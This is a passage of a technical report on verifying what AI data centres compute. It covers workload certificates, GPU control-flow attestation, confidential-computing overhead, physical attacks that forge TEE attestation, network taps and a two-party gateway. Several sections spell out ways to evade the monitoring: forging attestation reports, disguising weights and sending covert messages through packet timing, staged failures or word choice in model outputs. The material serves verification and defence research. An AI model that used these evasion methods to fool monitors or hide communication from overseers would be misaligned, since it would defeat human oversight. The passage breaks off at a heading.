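Baker and colleagues propose extending attestation to the declaration itself by having accelerators sign workload certificates, which describe how the chips produced a result. In the opening example, a certificate could link a recorded answer to the user's request and the approved model. Developers have released a limited open-source version, but no one has built the full design yet.

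The design relies on secure boot to ensure that every accelerator runs system software that enforces the rules. When the company loads a job, it must state whether the job is training or answering requests, and where the weights, training data and users' data will be in memory or in the data traffic. The system software then checks these statements against the code and the data. For example, data labelled as weights should be included in the exchanges between chips that training requires.

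This check is difficult if the company tries to evade it. The company could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output, so the software cannot simply treat whatever leaves the cluster as the model. It also can't rely on training data coming from outside, since the cluster could generate its own. Baker and colleagues list identifying disguised code, models and data as an open research problem.

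The company might also delete a certificate or avoid producing one. To guard against this, the chip could keep a count of its certificates in storage that the company cannot alter, and sign the count together with a fresh nonce whenever the verifier asks. The certificates could also record how many GPU-hours each job took. If the verifier knows how many chips the company has and how long they ran, it could detect missing certificates by comparing the recorded GPU-hours with the expected total. Alternatively, chips could lose some functions unless they regularly received confirmation that the verifier had their certificates.

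A cluster could also mix compliant and noncompliant chips. The noncompliant chips could exchange data without recording it, or a CPU could send unrecorded instructions to an otherwise compliant accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip check the others' certificates before working with them.

None of this works if the company can switch off secure boot without leaving evidence. If the verifier does not trust the vendor, the parties would also have to revoke the vendor's signing keys and produce their own reference values, perhaps by jointly simulating a compliant start-up on hardware they both accept.

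Baker and colleagues think on-chip checks could eventually give the clearest view of what accelerators do. But they expect that, without a major effort, hardware flaws will let companies bypass these checks, and that fixing the flaws could require replacing millions of chips. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technologies. They do not rule out that existing mechanisms are secure enough.

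### Control-flow attestation

Checking a program when it loads does not show which path it takes once it runs. A bug can let input overwrite part of the program's memory and send execution to the wrong instruction, while all the hashes taken at loading remain correct.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with control-flow attestation, which records a program's path and compares it with a map of the permitted jumps between instructions. Researchers had already done this for CPUs, but GPUs are harder because they run thousands of threads at once, and separate records for all of them would be enormous. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, so WarpGuard needs only one record per warp as long as the threads in it follow the same path.

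WarpGuard also records which kernel the CPU launches at each point in the program, and with how many threads. This can expose an attacker who swaps one approved model for another, which other checks would miss. In the paper's example, an attacker makes a robot run a model that was approved for a different task and usually outputs "no obstacle". The model's file is unchanged and its execution follows a permitted path, but the CPU launched it at the wrong point in the program.

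The team, most of whom work at Nvidia, tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. WarpGuard detected a reproduction of a published attack on GPU programs. The team calls the slowdown moderate across their benchmarks, which included eight AI inference workloads. These tests do not show how well the method would work on a data-centre GPU or a cluster of them.

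WarpGuard assumes that the hardware, operating system, drivers, Nvidia's CUDA software and the recording program are trustworthy, and that only the application is suspect. That is reasonable for a robot that receives malicious input, but in the regulator's case the company controls all the software and could alter the recorder. Running the recorder inside an attested virtual machine would help, though the verifier would then have to accept all the assumptions behind the virtual machine's attestation report.

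A program can also follow the right path and produce the wrong answer. If the company replaced the weights with others of the same size, the program could still execute the same instructions in the same order. The faulty multiplier in the earlier example would also go unnoticed, because the GPU executes the correct instructions and still gets 29.

### What confidential computing costs

A company that had to attest all its work would have to run all its accelerators in confidential mode, so even a modest slowdown could be expensive. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown by running the same work with confidential computing on and off on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) GPUs. Their inference tests used seven models, the largest with 397 billion parameters.

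Schambach and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one H200, a Hopper GPU, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. The slowdown shrank as they increased the number of requests processed at a time from 1 to 64.

| Work | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, tuned software | 1 B200 | under 1% |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 B200s | about 1.5% |
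| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | about 3% |
| Inference, standard software | 1 B200 | about 35–39% |
| Training, two in-house models (about 41 and 43 billion parameters) | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Inference, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 H200 | 35–63% lower throughput |

Comparing the H200 figures with the tuned B200 figures does not show the progress from Hopper to Blackwell, because the tests used different models and software. Software has a large effect, since the overhead on B200s alone ranged from under 1% to nearly 40%.

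Most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from sending commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that launching a kernel took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They then simulated generating one token for each of eight requests, which needed about 181 launches. Confidential mode raised the time from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds. When they packed all the launches into one prepared sequence, confidential mode raised the time only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, about 4%.

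Training is harder to speed up in this way because the accelerators constantly exchange data. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% overhead to encrypting this traffic. The arithmetic inside the GPU had almost no overhead.

These measurements are useful, but both authors work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they tested only one server. They did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a confidential virtual machine, or the overhead of sending data between servers, which large training runs do constantly. Their results show that the overhead of confidential mode can be low, but not whether it protects against a determined owner, because they assumed the system was secure.

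Confidential mode can also remove other evidence. Nvidia disables its detailed profiling tools and some precise timers in this mode because they could leak secrets. Encrypting the links between GPUs would also prevent a verifier's network tap from reading the traffic on them.

### When the owner is the suspect

Vendors design these protections against a powerful attacker. In Nvidia's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, watch and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, install different GPU firmware, or unplug the GPU. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package.

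CPU vendors exclude some physical attacks that are much easier to carry out. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always left out physical attacks. A cloud customer who trusts the host may accept this, but a company that wants to deceive a regulator has reason to attack its own machines, private access to them, and probably some spares to practise on.

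Researchers demonstrated three physical attacks on CPU TEEs in the autumn of 2025:

- In WireTap, as *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts, researchers obtained a signing key from an older type of Intel TEE and forged reports that Intel's checking software accepted.
- With Battering RAM, a team including KU Leuven researchers extracted sensitive information from protected cloud servers using limited physical access and equipment that cost less than 50 euros.
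- *TEE.fail* extended the threat to newer servers, and SecurityWeek reports that it yielded secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including attestation keys that can compromise Nvidia's GPU protection.

TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for AI verification. The researchers who discovered it, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say that the extracted keys let attackers run AI workloads with no TEE protection. Attackers can do this without the GPU's fused key. The CPU's report identifies the software that collects the GPU's evidence, so if an attacker can forge that report, the verifier has much less reason to believe the evidence. A regulator who checked only the signatures would not detect the forgery.

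AMD replied in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail does not change its position that attacks of this type are out of scope. These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised their customers, but they mean that a regulator cannot expect an update to make it safe to trust the owner of these CPUs with the CPUs' keys.

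Some later designs still claim more than this. *ENCLAVEX* (2026) includes physical probing of memory in its threat model, although it runs on the kind of CPU protection that TEE.fail broke. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who developed the TEE.fail attack, presented it in a 2026 poster, *Poster: TEE.fail*. They point out that vendors had moved TEEs from small protected programs on PC hardware to whole virtual machines on servers, and had significantly changed the hardware design in the process.

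WireTap recommends that networks relying on TEEs require further permission before anyone can join as a trusted node. That works for a network that can choose its operators, but a regulator has to check whichever companies own the chips, including those it has most reason to suspect.

### Where attestation is enough

A cloud customer can usually rely on attestation to protect its data if it trusts the chip's vendor and the host keeps outsiders away from the machines. The main remaining risk is that the host itself attacks the hardware, which contracts and reputation make less likely. Baker and colleagues describe a cooperative use of this kind, a pilot of confidential safety evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and OpenMined.

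Attestation also suits a laboratory that worries about intruders in its own servers, because the laboratory controls the building and gains nothing from forged reports. The report would show changes to the firmware and to any software measured at start-up. The laboratory would still need other protection against employees with access to the hardware and against attacks that begin after start-up.

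For a regulator checking a domestic company, attestation is useful but not sufficient. If an independent vendor made the chips, the company would probably need a physical attack or a security flaw to forge a report. Seals, cameras and surprise inspections could make a physical attack risky. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governance hardware should likewise make tampering detectable, the approach nuclear inspectors take, because no hardware is completely tamperproof. The regulator would still need separate evidence of which models ran and whether the company had declared all its work.

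Attestation is weaker evidence if the company being verified designs its own accelerators, as Google does with its TPUs. The company then controls the keys and the reference values, so a valid signature adds little to the company's own statement.

Rival states have this problem with almost every combination of chip vendor and host country. To check an American cluster, China would have to rely on keys and reference values from Nvidia, which operates under American law. The United States would have the same difficulty with a Chinese cluster of Huawei accelerators. If the Chinese cluster used Nvidia chips, American officials might trust the vendor, but the Chinese government would control the building and could attack the machines inside. Neither side could accept attestation as its only evidence unless it trusted both the vendor and whoever had physical control of the hardware.

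## What network traffic reveals about a cluster's work

An attestation report comes from the machine under suspicion. A network tap provides separate evidence because it copies the traffic entering and leaving the machines, regardless of what their firmware reports. How much a verifier can learn from that traffic depends on which links have taps.

### What each link carries

The links at the edge of the data centre carry users' requests and the model's answers, along with engineers' remote logins, scheduling commands and file uploads. This traffic is the easiest to interpret, since much of it is text. Cankaya (2026) argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a perfect record of it would make all other taps unnecessary, because nobody can use the accelerators without sending instructions in and getting results out.

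That argument assumes there is no other way in or out, and the company cannot hide much inside ordinary traffic. Cankaya estimates that strict formatting rules could limit hidden messages to roughly 100 bits a second. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 2,500 years. But the estimate is an informed guess, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps alone are enough.

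The storage network connects the servers to the machines that hold their files. A tap there records which datasets the cluster reads, which weights it loads, and when it saves a checkpoint (a copy of a partly trained model). This could expose a company that loads an undeclared model, but not one that loads an approved model and then uses it for undeclared jobs, because the approved model's weights are already in memory.

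The compute network connects accelerators in different servers and racks. When a model answers requests, this network carries activations (the intermediate outputs of the model's layers) and parts of the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text processed so far. During training, it also carries gradients. These arrays contain so many numbers that a single array practically identifies the calculation that produced it, but the verifier needs the declared model and inputs to repeat the calculation and compare the results.

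A tap between racks or servers misses traffic that stays inside a single rack or server. Google groups its TPUs into pods that can hold more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that a frontier training run could finish inside one pod without sending any traffic past a tap between pods.

| Tapped links | What they carry | What the traffic can identify | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre edge | Requests, answers, commands, file transfers | The task and its result | Calculations inside, and any messages hidden in ordinary traffic |
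| Storage network | Datasets, weights, checkpoints | Which models and data the cluster used | Undeclared use of a model already in memory |
| Compute network, between racks or pods | Activations, KV cache, gradients | A particular calculation, and large-scale training | Anything that stays inside a rack or pod |
| Inside a server or rack | Traffic between chips, and between a chip and its memory | Nearly everything the chips do together | Arithmetic inside a single chip |

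Baker and colleagues distinguish chip-level taps, which would cover the links in the last row, from taps at the level of servers or above. A chip-level tap would have to copy terabytes a second from connections that are partly proprietary. Manufacturers also package the memory with the accelerator, so adding a tap would require redesigning the hardware. Server-level taps could use network cards, switches or cables, which carry about 100 gigabytes a second and follow more open standards. Baker and colleagues think server-level taps would reveal less, and might work better as a supplement to recomputing declared work than as an independent guarantee.

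Baker and colleagues start at the end of the network where a tap would reveal most about the chips, while Cankaya starts at the opposite end, where a tap is cheapest and the traffic is easiest to read. Cankaya's choice looks better for a first system, because chip-level taps would need new hardware from the manufacturers whose chips are in question.

Some data centres send storage traffic and ordinary network traffic through the same switches, which complicates the choice of where to place taps. The verifier must ensure that every path it needs to monitor crosses at least one tap. Separate cables for each kind of traffic would help, because an inspector can see where a cable goes, while software writes the address on a packet and could falsify it.

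### From copied bits to a challenged record

A tap has to turn a stream of bits into a record that the company can reproduce months later. At the level of packets, Cankaya's capture and challenge procedure, outlined earlier, has six steps:

1. The tap copies the traffic, while the original continues to its destination.
2. The tap parses the copy. Networks split messages into packets and wrap each packet in headers, which hold addresses, sequence numbers and error checks. The tap reads the headers to find where the contents begin, but does not interpret the contents.
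3. The tap hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends out the hash. One group may end in the middle of an answer.
4. The company and the verifier each record when they received the hash.
5. The company computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which confirms that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the plaintext and writes the manifest.
6. Later, the verifier challenges a range of hashes. The isolated facility checks them against the plaintext and reassembles the packets into whole requests and answers.

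The second step is there because engineers rarely store headers, and some headers contain random values. If a hash covered a header that nobody had stored, the company could not reproduce the hash. The tap can either hash the contents alone or, if someone stores the headers, hash those too. Cankaya estimates that storing the headers would roughly triple the storage needed.

The fourth step has changed since the first design, in which the tap attached the time. Cankaya's system overview gives this job to the two parties, because a dishonest tap could hide a message in the last digits of a precise timestamp. The overview does not specify how many packets each hash should cover, but the parties would have to agree on a fixed rule.

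The company might not need to store every packet if it could regenerate them exactly. Ordinary operating systems make this difficult because they divide the same message into packets differently from run to run. According to the system overview, researchers have demonstrated networking software that produces the same packets every time, but they have not yet published this work.

### How much data crosses the edge

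Edge taps are cheap because a model's answers are small compared with the computation behind them. Cankaya calculates the output rate of a unit of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs, using speeds that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published for its own servers. Six servers process incoming prompts. The other 26 each generate about 14,800 output tokens a second, for a total of about 385,000.

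A common format sends each token in a separate message, together with an identifier, the time and the model's name. In this format the single token "Hello" takes up 228 characters. Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes per token:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB per second ≈ 0.77 Gb per second.

Incoming prompts add less than 2 MB per second, because a whole prompt travels in one message. A cheap 10 Gb-per-second network card could therefore monitor all 256 GPUs. The company would have to store about 8.3 terabytes a day for each unit, though compression should reduce this considerably, since most of each message is repeated packaging. Images would not change these figures much. In Cankaya's tests, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour as the bare text of a language model, but this packaging brings text to a comparable size.

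For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, the same calculation gives about 600 Gb per second. This is the least traffic that full use for inference would produce, and a real data centre also sends other data, so Cankaya prices a system that could handle 100 times as much traffic. It would need about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture, at $5,000 each, and about 300 transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals, at $450 each. The total is $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates as the cost of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre of that size.

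The estimate covers only the parts, not the guards, inspections and barriers that would stop the company from running a cable around the taps. These could easily cost more than the taps. The estimate also depends on the guess about other traffic, because Cankaya had no data on what crosses the edge of an AI data centre. But even if the real traffic were another ten times higher, the parts would cost only about 0.1% as much as the data centre.

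### Why internal traffic would be sampled

Recording all traffic becomes impractical inside the data centre. A one-terabyte drive takes nearly three hours to fill at the edge example's 96 MB per second, but only ten seconds at the 100 GB per second that Baker and colleagues give for a server-level tap.

For the storage network, Cankaya thinks the taps could still hash everything, as long as the company keeps the original files until the verifier has had a chance to check them. Storage traffic comes in bursts, for example when a server loads a model. Cankaya assumes, based on DeepSeek's published figures, that the links run at 6% of capacity on average, and that several units could share processors built to handle 12% of capacity. The company would then have to avoid filling all its storage links at once.

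The compute network carries too much traffic even for this. Cankaya puts the capacity of the links between one 256-GPU unit and the others at about 200 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the unit's edge traffic. The proposal is to split off a little light from each fibre in these links and send it to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA. The company cannot tell which fibre the switch has picked, so undeclared traffic on any link risks being detected.

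With these parts, the verifier would record about 0.01% of the traffic, which is enough to catch a large job. If a secret training run made 30,000 transfers, each with an independent 0.01% chance of capture, the verifier would have about a 95% chance of recording at least one. It would then have to recognise the transfer as undeclared. To make this easier, Cankaya wants the company to label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that the verifier knows which calculation to repeat.

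Hashes work badly for these samples. The company has to recompute any array of activations it has not stored, and a difference in the last digit of one number changes the whole hash. Cankaya suggests that the taps store the sampled arrays instead of hashes, which is practical because the samples are few. Alternatively, the company could record enough about its software and the conditions of each calculation to reproduce the arrays bit for bit, but Cankaya considers this more speculative.

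All the figures below are Cankaya's 2026 estimates of the upfront cost of parts. Nobody has yet checked them by building such a system at full scale.

| Taps | Estimated share of data-centre cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Under 0.01% to about 0.01% | 100 times the traffic of the inference example |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | Hashes only, shared processors, suitable fibre already installed |
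| Optical links of the compute network | 0.2–1.5% | Random samples only; cost rises for links closer to the chips |

The storage figure is uncertain, because an appendix to the same study gives 0.6–0.75%. The listed parts cost between $35,000 and $60,000 in total for a unit worth about $12 million, which matches the lower range. Adding about $40,000 for replacement transceivers, where the existing fibre is unsuitable, gives roughly the higher range.

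Supply could be a bigger obstacle than cost. The sampling design needs one optical switch for each 256-GPU unit. Cankaya cites an estimate that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15 million H100s, which would need almost 60,000 switches. A projected 100 million by 2027, also cited by Cankaya, would need about 390,000. Manufacturers made around 10,000 switches in 2023, and one forecast is for more than 50,000 in 2029. Cankaya therefore expects a treaty to begin with edge taps, add storage taps over some months or a year, and take several years to cover the compute network unless governments treat it as urgent.

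### Inference needs a smaller perimeter than training

A verifier can avoid recording much of this internal traffic by drawing a perimeter around a group of accelerators and recording only what crosses it. For inference, Cankaya's system overview suggests perimeters of a few hundred accelerators. A group that size can hold a complete copy of a large model, so the activations and KV cache stay inside, and only requests, answers, files and commands have to cross. Groups that serve different users don't need to exchange activations.

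Training does not divide up this way, because the groups training a model, which may number in the tens or even hundreds, have to combine their gradients before the next step. The verifier can either put the whole training cluster inside one perimeter or sample the gradients and checkpoints that cross between groups. A large perimeter needs fewer taps, but more work can happen inside it without sending traffic over a monitored link.

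Small perimeters could also restrict what the company does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggested bandwidth limits low enough to prevent training but high enough for inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI accelerators in which such limits separated the two. In 2026 the engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray of accelerators. A bandwidth limit is simpler than a tap because nobody has to interpret the traffic, but it cannot show which model answered a request.

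### Splitting light

A passive optical tap is a glass splitter. It adds practically no delay and needs no power, but it weakens the signal by diverting part of the light. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB means half the power and 10 dB means a tenth. If the tap diverts a fraction *f* of the light, the original signal loses

−10 log₁₀(1 − *f*) dB.

In Cankaya's calculation, diverting half the light weakens the signal by 3 dB and diverting a tenth weakens it by 0.46 dB. Imperfections and joints account for up to 0.3 dB more. Fast links have little power to spare, but Cankaya finds that taps which divert 5% or 10% should work on single-mode fibre, which has a very thin core, carries signals a long way and usually connects units to one another.

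Multimode fibre, which has a wider core, is common on short links because its transceivers are cheaper. A 5% tap on this fibre leaves enough light for the original signal only if the cable runs directly between machines. Even then, the diverted copy is too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier is available. Replacing the transceivers would cost about 1% of the data centre's total cost, or about 0.1% if the company specified the right ones when ordering the equipment. The industry is moving towards single-mode fibre anyway. Google's TPU pods pose a separate difficulty because they send light in both directions through the same fibre, which uses up most of the power that a tap would need.

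A tap that takes less light disturbs the link less but gives the verifier a fainter copy. Cankaya calculates that a 10% tap on a 400-gigabit link would produce a copy between 0.3 dB below and 2.7 dB above what a good laboratory receiver needs, depending on the transmitter. More sensitive receivers, already used commercially for long-distance links, would make up the shortfall. The next generation of links sends twice as many symbols a second and needs considerably more light, so the copy would probably need amplification.

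Some of this evidence comes from measurements of ordinary networks. The fibre manufacturer Corning tested 400-gigabit transceivers through its own tap, which diverted half the light, and added further loss until the error rate reached a set limit. It ran each transceiver over only half its rated distance, which a data centre with longer cables could not do. Cankaya also cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which received light varied widely from link to link, and infers that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably increase failures across many thousands of links. Such failures matter in training because one brief fault can interrupt a job that involves the whole cluster.

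An active tap receives the signal, processes it and sends it on. It can rewrite headers and even out the timing of packets, which removes places to hide messages. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes a device that combines active and passive taps for this purpose. The processing adds a delay that hardly matters at the cluster's edge, because a language model takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, but it would matter between accelerators that wait for one another at every step.

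An active tap also cuts the link if it breaks. The 256-GPU unit in the example earns about $67,000 a day at Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million tokens, so its owner would want a spare tap. Stock exchanges already depend on similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Such taps can therefore be fast and reliable, though exchanges do not have to defend them against a hostile state that owns the building.

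### The spread of copper

Manufacturers often prefer copper cables, which are cheaper, for links of up to 3 to 5 metres inside racks. An electrical signal at these speeds is harder to split than a beam of light because it arrives so distorted that a processor has to reconstruct it before anyone can copy it.

Cankaya describes two ways to tap copper links. A switch maker such as Nvidia could add an output to the switch chip that joins the accelerators, to copy some of the traffic. This would not slow the traffic, but it requires the vendor's help and a new chip. The other way is to insert a retimer, which cleans up and retransmits the signal, and have its maker add an output for the copy. Current retimers delay the signal by about 60 nanoseconds per pass. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach production.

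Operators may resist the retimers. In Converge Digest's *TeraSignal Introduces Intelligent Redriver for 200G Copper Interconnects*, the chip company TeraSignal says that the largest cloud operators are looking for ways to remove retimers from these links because of the delay. TeraSignal sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this claim, but the delay is also a serious drawback by Cankaya's own figures.

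Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs by copper, and its planned NVL576 would connect about eight times as many. Cankaya thinks that one NVL576 rack could train a model that counted as frontier in early 2026. The gradients would travel only over copper, so optical taps would not record them. The verifier would have to rely on the edge and storage taps. These should still record the training data going in and the finished weights coming out, unless the company generated the data inside the rack and kept the weights there.

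### What Amodo has tested

Amodo is trying to replace some of these calculations with measurements. Its *Network Tapping for AI Verification: A Technical Assessment* compares tap technologies by signal loss, reliability and delay. Cankaya's system overview describes the assessment but still lists passive splitting at current speeds under realistic conditions as an open question that Amodo is studying. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, that it is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200 GPUs, but it gives no results.

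A secondhand account suggests that much remains to be done. A status report by Amodo listed 17 engineering projects that this approach needs and graded only four as active, according to *Fides*, an anonymous developer's open-source software testbed for a tap that monitors inference.

### When the auditor cannot read the recording

Encryption is a problem for taps because the isolated facility must read a request before replaying it. A hash of encrypted traffic would still show that the company had not altered its record, but the facility could do little with a record that nobody can decrypt.

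Encryption often doesn't prevent the traffic from being read. Cankaya explains that the encryption between users and an AI provider usually ends at the provider's own servers outside the data centre, so traffic at the data centre's edge is often already plaintext. If the provider encrypts its internal links, it normally holds the keys, and can store them and give them to the isolated facility after a session ends.

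A TEE changes this because it deliberately hides the keys from the machine's operator. If the TEE creates a key for one session and then deletes it, neither the company nor the manufacturer can recover it. An honest company would then be unable to answer a challenge, which would give a dishonest company an excuse for not answering. Cankaya notes that most frontier AI work still runs on unencrypted internal networks, and that Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's accelerators do not encrypt the links between chips. But Nvidia is moving towards encrypting all its links, and Blackwell can already encrypt NVLink.

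The simplest remedy is to leave the monitored links unencrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest using confidential computing only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware or, if the chips allow it, disclosing keys only to computers that the company supervises. The verifier's checks could also run inside the TEE, where the data are readable, but the verifier would then have to trust the TEE's manufacturer again. Alternatively, an active tap in the middle of the connection could decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, though Cankaya expects this to be more complex and to slow the traffic.

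Leaving links unencrypted removes a protection that some customers pay for. Cankaya replies that taps can guard against the same threat, since they would record a dishonest operator sending customers' data out of the building. This protection is weaker, because a TEE is meant to stop the operator from reading the data at all, whereas a tap can only help show afterwards that the data left. An operator who read the data inside the building and sent nothing out would leave no trace at the edge.

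## Monitoring devices that neither side has to trust

Neither side has reason to accept a network tap supplied by the other. The tap can read everything that crosses its link, so the company, as prover, fears that it will pass customers' data or model weights to the verifier. The verifier fears that the tap will omit or alter traffic that would expose cheating, or let hidden messages through in traffic that looks normal.

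Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device is meant to address both fears. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world, and contains some processors that only the company trusts and others that only the verifier trusts. Glass splitters copy the processors' output so each side can check what the other's processors send.

### One packet through the gateway

Suppose the approved model has answered a user's request, and a packet holding part of the answer is leaving the data centre. The company will encrypt it further along the route, so it is still readable. It passes through the device as follows:

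1. The cable from the servers ends at the device, which converts the packet from light into electrical bits. The verifier relies on guards and inspections here, because the company could otherwise run another cable around the device.
2. A processor called an active warden overwrites every header field whose value the sender can choose freely. It fills padding with zeros, and where a value has to be unpredictable it uses a random number that the two sides generated together. Neither side has to trust the warden, because splitters copy its output to a checking device on each side, and both devices know which numbers it should have used.
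3. The warden holds packets briefly, for example for 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them no longer carry information.
4. A hash processor hashes the contents of a group of packets. The verifier relies on this processor. The company does not trust it, but has to let it read the traffic.
5. The hashes pass through a second retiming stage, which the company controls and relies on. It removes any message that the hash processor might have hidden in the timing or the light. A splitter returns a copy of the output to the hash processor, which can detect whether the company changed or dropped a hash.
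6. Another splitter gives the company a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. The company computes the same hashes from its own records and checks that nothing else was sent.

The user receives the answer as usual. To keep connections working, the warden has to store what it changed. For example, each side of an ordinary internet connection picks a starting number and counts up from it as it sends data. If the server starts at 5,000 and the agreed random number is 9,000, the warden adds 4,000 to all the server's later numbers on that connection and subtracts 4,000 from the acknowledgements that come back. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing this takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

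The company also risks revealing short messages through the hashes themselves. If a hash covered a message with only one token, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens a model can produce, in the standard packaging, and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues consider a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of specialised Bitcoin-mining hardware. If about 1,000 tokens were plausible at each position, one such chip could recover any sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash within a month.

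One suggested safeguard is to put at least 10 tokens in each message, and another is to hash about 100 packets together. By the same arithmetic, the chip would need more than 100 million years to try every plausible 10-token sequence. But a verifier could use a language model to try the most likely sentences first, so hashing many packets together is safer.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

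The warden can't fill every field with zeros. The starting number of a connection has to be random, because outsiders who could predict it could insert false data into the connection. But a side that chose the number alone could use it to carry a message, so Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol in which each side commits to a number before seeing the other's.

Suppose they need a four-bit number. The company picks 1011 and the verifier picks 0110. Each adds a salt to its number to prevent guessing, hashes the two together and sends the hash. After both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and salts, and each checks that the other's hash matches. They then combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree:

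1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

To make the result 0000, the company would have to pick 0110, but it committed to its number before it knew the verifier's. The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random. The two sides prepare these numbers in bulk and the warden uses them in order, so packets do not have to wait for a coin flip.

One side could still refuse to reveal its number. The side that reveals last already knows the result, and if it dislikes that result, it could pretend that its equipment had crashed. If the two sides then started again, a side that wanted a particular bit to be 1 could raise the chance of getting a 1 from 1/2 to 3/4 by refusing once. Cankaya and colleagues do not give a rule for this case.

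Preparing the numbers in bulk limits the damage because a refusal discards a whole batch. A party that wanted one particular 20-bit pattern would also need about a million attempts on average. It would be sensible to record each refusal as a fault and investigate when there are too many. If the supply of numbers ran out, the link would have to stop, since letting either side fill in the values would defeat the purpose.

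### One-way links and fresh light

Both sides depend on the splitters, so both have to inspect them. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together so that some light passes from one to the other. It has no transistors or firmware, and Cankaya expects inspectors to be able to check it with a microscope. If a thorough check would destroy the part, they can take a randomly chosen splitter to a laboratory and plug in a replacement. Inspectors only need to confirm that the part contains no logic, which is much easier than ruling out hidden functions in a processor.

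Some links should carry information in only one direction. For example, when the verifier sends a challenge into the isolated facility that examines the company's records, nothing should come back along the same fibre. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. As a further precaution, the sending end can have a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end a detector but no laser. The company can also put splitters on both sides of the isolator and raise the alarm if it sees light going the wrong way.

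A splitter copies whatever light it receives, including signals that an ordinary receiver would miss, such as an extra colour or a change in polarisation. Regeneration removes these signals by converting the light into electrical bits and using a new laser to send on only the bits. The company controls the regeneration equipment for the hashes, so the verifier needs the returned copy in step 5.

### What can still pass through the gateway

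Several covert channels remain open even after headers are rewritten and light is regenerated. The table gives estimates by Cankaya and colleagues, with their figure for packet counts converted into bits per second. The last two rows assume that a data centre has 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity on users' requests and that a company controls all the outputs.

| Possible channel | Estimated limit | Further defence |
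|---|---|---|
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 1,900 bits per second on a 100 Gb-per-second link | Fixed number of packets per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | No figure, but potentially very high | Fixed order of connections |
| Pretended hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day | Checks on failure rates; random interruptions added by the warden |
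| Choice of words in model outputs | About 40 million bits per second | More exact replay of the outputs |

The first figure comes from the number of packets that fit into one window. That is up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, so choosing how many to send conveys about 19 bits. If the count and order are fixed, the only remaining choice is when to open and close connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to convey much less, but do not say how much. Fixed counts would presumably also require filler packets on quiet connections, which would use some of the link's capacity.

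The failure estimate uses the failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. An answer of up to 8,000 tokens can break off at 8,000 different points, so each failure conveys at most 13 bits. No comparable data were available for GPUs that answer requests, and collecting some would be an easy way to improve the estimate.

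Model outputs are by far the largest channel. To get close to the limit of 100 bits per second that Cankaya hoped for at the data centre's edge, a verifier would have to replay the outputs almost exactly.

The device also does little about incoming messages. Users' requests can contain any text or image, and rewriting them without changing their meaning might make the answers worse. The company could therefore still send its servers instructions for a secret job, but the gateway is meant to stop the results from coming out.

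### Routes around the gateway

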